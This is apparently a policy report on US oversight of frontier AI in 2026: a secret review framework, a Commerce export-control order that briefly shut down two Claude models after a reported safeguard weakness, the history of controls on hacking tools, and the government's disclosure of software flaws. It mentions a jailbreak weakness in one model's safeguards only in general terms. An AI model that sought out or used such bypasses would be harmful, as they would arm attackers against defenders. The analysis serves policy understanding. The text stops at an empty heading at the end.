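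The effect on competition is more immediate. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could comment on a draft, then judge whether a model still in training was likely to be covered and plan its launch accordingly, while smaller rivals have to guess whether theirs will be.

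Some rivals would be hurt more than others. Axios expects many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, which would spare them the delay and the cost of secure storage. A small company whose closed model is close to the threshold is worse off, because it may face the review without having seen the rules. Some open-source companies told Nolan they worry that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", although the order provides for no such approval.

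The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a compromise that would keep the benchmark classified. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would assess models against it, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies. An extra assessor would also take up part of a 30-day window. Under the same proposal, the standards agency NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This has no comparable drawback and would answer much of the complaint about favouritism.

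### How voluntary the review is

For legal reasons, the order almost had to make participation "voluntary". Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that a president needs authority from Congress to require licences, that the order invokes no such authority, and that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without it. An informal request is much harder for a court to block. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company agreed, and there was no permit requirement to challenge.

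Critics of different political leanings conclude that the review is in effect a licence. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank that favours technological progress, described the programme in June as a de facto preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used similar language in August, as did the Center for American Progress. OpenAI had gone along with the request but did not want such government involvement to become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk-analysis firm RANE. RANE warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors.

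Government purchasing could also put pressure on companies to take part in the review. Agencies could favour suppliers that do, which would leave a company that wants federal contracts little choice. The order attaches no such condition to contracts, but the prediction is plausible. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court since February over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", which threatens a supplier's military business. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI took note of how the government treated its competitor. Officials have also pressed companies openly. In June they urged Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google had done, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

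The evidence for a hidden licence is strongest for June and July, when the GPT-5.6 launch waited for the administration's approval, and weaker for the period since the framework took effect. OpenAI released Astra two days after concluding that the model had reached the company's highest danger level, so the review evidently did not cause a long delay just before release. A much better test would be a company refusing a government request and still launching on schedule.

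Other critics want openly mandatory rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

The administration chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord under which the companies would strengthen internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee examine the results. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

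Senators pressed for a larger federal role the following month. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation and executive action (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). Her aims included federal testing. Six days later, she and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Senate's military cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to the administration asking for a national response built on standards, testing and auditing. They want more money and expertise for CAISI, and enough capacity at the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test models independently, with qualified private testers adding to that work (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). This would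 give civilian agencies a much larger share of the testing than Section 3 does.

Their letter went to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs a new White House task force on AI. The task force began work that week with 120 days to finish, and has told developers to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, says the task force's first difficulty is reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

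Mandatory rules could also restrain the government. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require public disclosure, let courts review the decision and possibly let lawmakers overturn it. This would give the government a power over developers that Section 3 does not grant. It would also give a company whose release was delayed a formal decision to contest, which OpenAI did not have during the 12 days before the general release of GPT-5.6.

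## Export controls: from hacking tools in 2013 to two Claude models in 2026

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, received a formal order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Governments had been trying to control hacking tools through export law since 2013, and it took them years to find wording that didn't also obstruct the people who repair software.

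### What counts as an export

Export controls let a government decide which goods and knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system for items with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority, and the Export Administration Regulations set out the detailed rules.

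An exporter first checks whether the item is on a control list, which covers physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use them. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the listing, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A company may be free to ship a machine tool to a car factory in Norway but have no chance of a licence to ship it to a missile plant in China. For some transactions BIS grants a licence exception, a standing permission to export without applying for a licence. Software and information published for anyone to obtain generally fall outside the system, so export law does little to restrict an open-weight model once its developer has posted it.

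Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, as Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". If a chip company in Boston lets an Indian engineer on a work visa read controlled source code, the law treats this as exporting the code to India. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under the rule. The rule exists because people can take knowledge home with them, but it requires a company to know the citizenship of everyone it gives access to the technology.

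BIS can also act against a single company without changing the list, by sending it a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule.

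### Separating hacking tools from research

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe but not China, to keep common lists of weapons and dual-use items. The lists take effect in a member state only when it writes them into its own law. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists. European firms such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists, and the members wanted to be able to block such sales.

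They defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective measures. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. Spyware fits this definition, but so do many exploits. For example, an exploit that overwrites the address of a program's next instruction changes the program's path.

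The members controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled because security analysts regularly send malware samples abroad. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because a good vulnerability report explains how to exploit the vulnerability, and that explanation is also information for developing intrusion software.

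BIS published a draft American version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, and BIS said the controlled technology would include proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Officials would normally have refused licences for products with zero-day capabilities.

Researchers objected that the draft would block the reporting of flaws. Someone in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence before sending the company a working exploit and an explanation. A multinational's own security staff would have needed licences to discuss a flaw with colleagues abroad, or with a foreign national in the same office. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Flaws would have stayed open while applicants waited. BIS received more than 260 comments and never put the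 draft into force.

Events in Japan supported this fear. The country had already adopted the 2013 controls, and in 2015 HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulty of complying with them. Researchers at such contests win prizes for demonstrating flaws, which the organisers then report to the manufacturers.

The United States renegotiated the text with the other members, and in December 2017 they agreed on two exemptions from the control on technology. One covers "vulnerability disclosure", which includes identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, and analysing it with them. The other covers "cyber incident response", the exchange of information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the control on tools by replacing the broad term "operation" with "command and control", and exempted software limited to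 installing updates with the owner's permission.

BIS didn't bring its own controls into force until 2022, along with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows most exports of these tools without an application. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and it sharply limits exports to government bodies in countries such as China and Russia. Exporters also can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

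Nobody found a technical description that separates an attacker's tool from a researcher's, because a tool for authorised break-in tests does the same things as a spy's. So the drafters wrote exemptions based on purpose and recipient. These protect a researcher who reports a flaw to the manufacturer, but give less help to two researchers who exchange techniques when there is no manufacturer to notify. They also require exporters to know things they may be unable to check. Before the final US rule, Microsoft objected that a company often can't tell whether an outside researcher is working on behalf of a government, but BIS kept the restriction.

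The controls reached some of their intended targets. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers of the FinFisher group with exporting Gamma's spyware without a licence. Both cases involved companies that sold a finished product to identifiable customers, the situation export law handles best.

The 2013 categories fit a general-purpose AI model badly. They cover software "specially designed" or modified for tasks such as generating intrusion software, but Anthropic designed Fable 5 to do many other things. A model trained specifically to write exploits would fit better. The Commerce Department used different powers in June 2026.

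### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and was one of Glasswing's launch partners, so officials had reason to take the report seriously. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model.

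Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks that morning in which the administration failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

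In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including those on its own staff, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the relevant laws but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

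| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, evening | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

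Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave a fuller account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said that the government had warned Anthropic about the weakness, that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials had then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks said the government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

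There may have been another reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would better explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had far fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted partners. But the claim comes from a single unnamed person familiar with the matter.

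On the evening of the order, Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said the flaws Fable had identified were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present, so a general standard of recalling models over one narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair, transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

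Later tests by Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the result, supported its description of the weakness. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, among them Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. The report adds that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

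Critics suspected a different motive, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over its refusal to let the military use Claude for certain purposes. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. Those facts justify some suspicion. But officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 that same month, and they lifted Anthropic's controls within three weeks, which would be odd if they had wanted to ruin the company.

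Anthropic had also supplied much of the argument for treating its model as dangerous when it told the public in April that Mythos was too risky to release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

### The terms for restoring access

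Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. Co-founder Tom Brown took part in the negotiations while Amodei stayed out of them, which reduced the friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations named in an annex to a second letter use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the approved group as over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). For a short period, a cabinet secretary was therefore deciding, organisation by organisation, who could use a restricted commercial model that Anthropic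 had been distributing at its own discretion.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, therefore became available again before Fable. This is consistent with differential access, because officials knew who would use Mythos 5 but could not know who would use Fable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. DW lists the three commitments that he cited:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them before others raised them.
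- It would work with the government on protocols for releasing these models and future ones.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported weakness in over 99% of cases. It promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, computing power for official tests, and quick notice of serious failures. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for rating such failures. The scale would consider how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much more work an attacker must do, and how easily others can find the method. With an agreed scale on 12 June, officials and Anthropic could at least have argued about the same measurements. By Anthropic's account, the reported weakness would have scored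 low on the first, how far it takes a user beyond existing tools.

These terms are much less definite than a licence would have been. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter also imposes nothing on other developers, who cannot tell what they would have to do to avoid a similar order.

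Anthropic acted as though some controls remained. On 30 June, when it no longer needed a licence, it was still coordinating with the government before restoring Mythos 5 access for its remaining American and foreign partners. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the president's voluntary review scheme for new models (S&P Global, 2026).

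### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, a regulation, lets BIS send an "is informed" letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

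The second provision concerns hostile military intelligence. It fits the order poorly because the order covered every foreign national, including a nurse in Norway and a Canadian programmer in Seattle. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

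Anthropic would probably be exporting Claude if it sent the model's weights to a company abroad, since the recipient could then run the model. It is less clear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude, because ordinary users receive only answers. BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if the users received no code or controlled technology.

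The deemed-export rule raises the same difficulty for foreigners inside the United States, because it applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model does not reveal the technology inside it. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The rule also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

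The government has two plausible replies. One is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. The argument has some force if distillation transfers much of the hacking ability, but it would justify limits on mass questioning better than a ban on every foreign user.

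Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology. An explanation of how to build an exploit is information for developing intrusion software, so the controls that began in 2013 might cover it. But on this theory the department would have to look at particular answers, and the exemptions for reporting flaws and the American licence exception would protect many of them. Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention specific answers.

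Congress and BIS have both acted as if remote access needed new rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. In November BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power abroad, mainly by requiring licences for the chips that go into foreign data centres. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

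The same rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025 but which BIS never enforced. The repeal removed the clearest regulation the department could have used to control a model's weights, leaving it with less specific powers such as those it used in June.

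Four House members from both parties also questioned the department's procedure, asking Lutnick whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for controlling an emerging technology. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, also asks for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. Kessler later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not required one. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

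The government had a fairly strong legal case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling all foreign use. No court had time to rule before access returned. Legion, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5 (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). It asked the court to strike down the order as beyond the department's authority, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. An agency can therefore get much of what it wants from a legally doubtful order if the company complies at once and the agency lifts the order quickly.

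### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not bar US citizens from using either model. Anthropic blocked their access because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off Americans travelling abroad, who were allowed to use the models, and still let in foreign students and workers in the United States, who were barred. An email address and a payment card don't establish citizenship, and a driving licence generally doesn't either, so the photo ID check that Anthropic now uses for individual security researchers would not have been enough by itself to establish a user's citizenship.

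Business customers made the problem worse. A company might have built Fable into an internal tool, a customer service system or an automated agent. Anthropic would then have seen only the company's account, not the people making the requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that any of these uses could give a foreign national indirect access. Anthropic would have needed every customer to check its employees and users, and faced criminal penalties if it got this wrong.

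The nationality rule took effect immediately, on a Friday evening, and Anthropic could not have built a service restricted to verified Americans that quickly for a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The rule was in practice an order to shut down, and officials had asked for a shutdown before they sent the letter. With several months' notice, Anthropic could have built such a service for large employers that already keep citizenship records, as defence contractors do.

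### What the order did for security

The order affected the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. It also affected the partners with Mythos 5, including companies that maintain widely used software. About 200 organisations belonged to Glasswing before the order, but only about half that number were on the approved list two weeks later. Foreign partners waited longer than American ones, which damaged allies' confidence in American suppliers.

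More than 80 security specialists had signed an open letter of protest to Lutnick by 14 June, and nearly 150 by 16 June. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Some signatories worked for companies with an interest in access, such as Nvidia, a Glasswing partner.

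The immediate damage to defence was probably smaller than the protest implied. Opus 4.8, which already handled most of Fable users' security requests, stayed available throughout. Partners had used Mythos 5 for only three days. The order named only the two June models, so partners who still had Mythos Preview could presumably return to it. A partner that had to stop work would have lost more. With a mean wait of 90 days for patches, delaying a patch's release by 18 days means that when it comes out, 18% of machines lack a patch they would otherwise have had.

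If weaker models could produce the same results as the reported weakness, closing it took almost nothing from hackers who knew about those alternatives, one of which was an open-weight model that no American order could withdraw. Officials may still have been right to worry that someone would extend the method and reach abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a way to defeat Fable's safeguards broadly, but it expected someone to find one eventually. A temporary pause to investigate was therefore defensible given what was known on 12 June, but the case for it weakened with each day of testing.

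The order did produce a stronger classifier and a closer working relationship between Anthropic and the government's testers. It is less clear that a worldwide shutdown was necessary to achieve this, since Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before release and was already talking to officials. The best argument that it was necessary is Sacks's account, in which Amodei refused to act until Lutnick imposed the controls. The new classifier also makes defenders' work harder, because it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

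The longer-term effects are harder to measure and may matter more. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, describes two opposite mistakes. Controlling too little lets adversaries get technology they can use against the United States, while controlling too much sends foreign buyers to other suppliers and deprives American companies of the revenue that pays for their next products. Reinsch has seen excessive controls on encryption, satellites and night vision equipment. He also doubts that a technical fix for a model's safeguards will ever be permanent.

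BIS could have written a narrower rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and list them in its holding category for items it has not yet fully classified. Every developer would then know which models needed a licence. Such a definition would probably be hard to write, as it was for intrusion software, and would need outside comment before it took effect. For hacking tools, that process took more than eight years, from the Wassenaar members' decision in 2013 to the American rule in 2022. By comparison, Anthropic released five numbered versions of Mythos or Fable between June and November 2026.

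## What the US government does with the flaws and models it holds

When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two Claude models in June 2026, it feared that a hostile state would get hold of an American hacking capability. This had already happened in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept for its own use. North Korean and Russian hackers then used it in two of the most destructive cyberattacks on record.

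### EternalBlue

The flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. A specially built message could overwrite memory and let the sender run code on the machine without a password or anyone clicking on anything. Press reports at the time said the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen it.

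The last column of the table is an illustration. It assumes, as in the earlier calculations, that machines receive a patch at a constant rate, with a mean wait of 90 days.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch | Machines still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 | 100% |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 71% |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 | 52% |
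| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 | 31% |

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and copied itself to other vulnerable machines it could reach. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. NotPetya entered through an infected update to Ukrainian tax software and spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their data. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

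The WannaCry worm struck on 12 May, two months after Microsoft released an update that protected against it, so much of the damage was due to slow patching. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, owners would have had years to install the fix. The attackers would also have had to build their own exploit instead of using the leaked one. NotPetya is harder to blame on slow patching because it also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could bring down a company that had patched nearly all the rest.

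The NSA's warning did help. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw only from the leak, every Windows machine would have been open to attack on the day the exploit became public.

### How agencies decide what to disclose

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a zero-day or keep it. The process dates from 2010 but stayed classified until 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this, and revealed the process to support its claim that the government would have disclosed such a serious flaw. The process had barely functioned until then. In Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says that between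 2010 and 2013 the NSA was the only agency reviewing its flaws, and did so internally.

The Washington Times (2017) reported that the first Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017 amid concern about hacking tools the government had lost control of. The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosing a flaw the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

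Ten departments and agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw: Defense (which includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office. The group has no representatives from software makers or the public. Its members consider how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much harm would follow, and whether users could protect themselves without a patch. They weigh this against the intelligence the government could gather by using the flaw, whether it could get the same intelligence another way, and how disclosure would affect relations with companies and allies.

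An agency that finds a zero-day describes it to the NSA, which the charter makes the secretariat, and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The NSA has one business day to tell the other members, who have five days to respond. If they can't agree, they vote. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to inform the maker. They can also compromise, for example by warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw. Each year the members reconsider the flaws they have kept, and they reconsider a flaw within one business day if they learn that criminals or foreign states are exploiting it.

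Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement, which a seller will want if it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers. Flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding are also exempt. Agencies must report these exclusions to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there were.

Officials have long said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* was the only count available when Senator Ron Wyden published it in early 2025. It reports 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were flaws new to the process and ten were flaws the board had kept in earlier years. It doesn't include the number of flaws the board kept that year. If the 90% figure applied to the new flaws, the board reviewed about 32 of them and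 kept about three. At that rate, the board would need more than three years to accumulate ten kept flaws, so agencies had evidently been holding some for years or had kept a larger share in the past.

ODNI also says that the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the disclosed flaws were patched. The government therefore can't tell how much protection its disclosures provide.

Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can estimate risk reliably. She told Zetter Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices, cash machines and industrial systems contain its code. The government presumably knows less than Microsoft about where that code runs.

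Congress has put only the reporting requirement into law. An administration can change the rest as long as it tells the intelligence committees. Columbia University researcher Jason Healey warned in the same article that the second Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, might make keeping flaws the default.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The main argument for keeping a flaw secret is that it can produce intelligence the government couldn't get otherwise. The National Cryptologic Foundation (2017) cites Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator at the time, who wrote that some flaws let the government uncover "extremely capable actors" who would otherwise operate unseen. Disclosing a flaw can also expose past American operations, because a foreign agency that learns of the flaw can search its old records for signs that somebody used it.

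Keeping a flaw secret is dangerous mainly if someone else finds or steals it. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often a second party finds the same flaw, and they got quite different rates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, although a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months.

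In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied records of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.4% for OpenSSL, but that figure is based on just two rediscovered flaws out of 57.

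An earlier version of the study gave 15% to 20%. Schneier suggested in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* that flaws the US government was keeping might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The researchers then found that Google's testing software had generated many of the Chrome duplicates. They lowered the rates for both browsers and dropped the estimate about the flaws the government was keeping.

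The remaining gap between the studies comes largely from what they counted. Ablon and Bogart counted a match only when someone made a privately held flaw public, so their data would miss a Chinese agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues counted a match when any two parties, including Google's own staff, reported the same flaw. They could observe a second report only until the patch came out, which might take only days, so their method misses later discoveries.

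RAND's collection also contained only flaws that somebody had already built an exploit for, while some of those in *Taking Stock* may be impossible to exploit. Easier flaws probably attract more finders. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1% of those one level less serious.

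RAND's figure is probably more accurate for the NSA's collection, because the agency also selects flaws it can exploit. Herr and colleagues concede that they can't make a strong claim about government flaws. The only evidence they offer is the Shadow Brokers leak, in which somebody else had already found and used one of five serious flaws. Five flaws are too few to establish a rate, and nobody knows whether the leaked tools were typical.

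People drew opposite policy conclusions from these numbers. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last a long time, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose a flaw from the NSA's stockpile. Herr told CyberScoop that at the higher rediscovery rate, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more aggressively.

A simple calculation shows why the rate matters. Suppose that r is the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within a year, that one finder in five would attack rather than report it, and that an attack would cause $1 billion in damage. The expected damage in the first year is then

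r × 0.2 × $1 billion,

and the chance that nobody else has found the flaw after five years is (1 − r)⁵.

| Chance that someone else finds it within a year | Expected damage in the first year | Chance that nobody has after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's rate) | $11 million | 75% |
| 12.7% (overall rate in *Taking Stock*) | $25 million | 51% |
| 21.9% (Android) | $44 million | 29% |
| 50% (assumed) | $100 million | 3% |

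A rising rate of rediscovery weakens the case for secrecy. The public bears more risk each year, and the agency can expect less time to use a flaw, because even a friendly finder will get it patched. The calculation also leaves out theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue. If an agency has a 5% chance each year of losing its tools, the yearly chance that someone else gets a given flaw nearly doubles from RAND's 5.7%. A thief is also more likely than the average finder to use the flaw in an attack.

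### When a model can find the flaw cheaply

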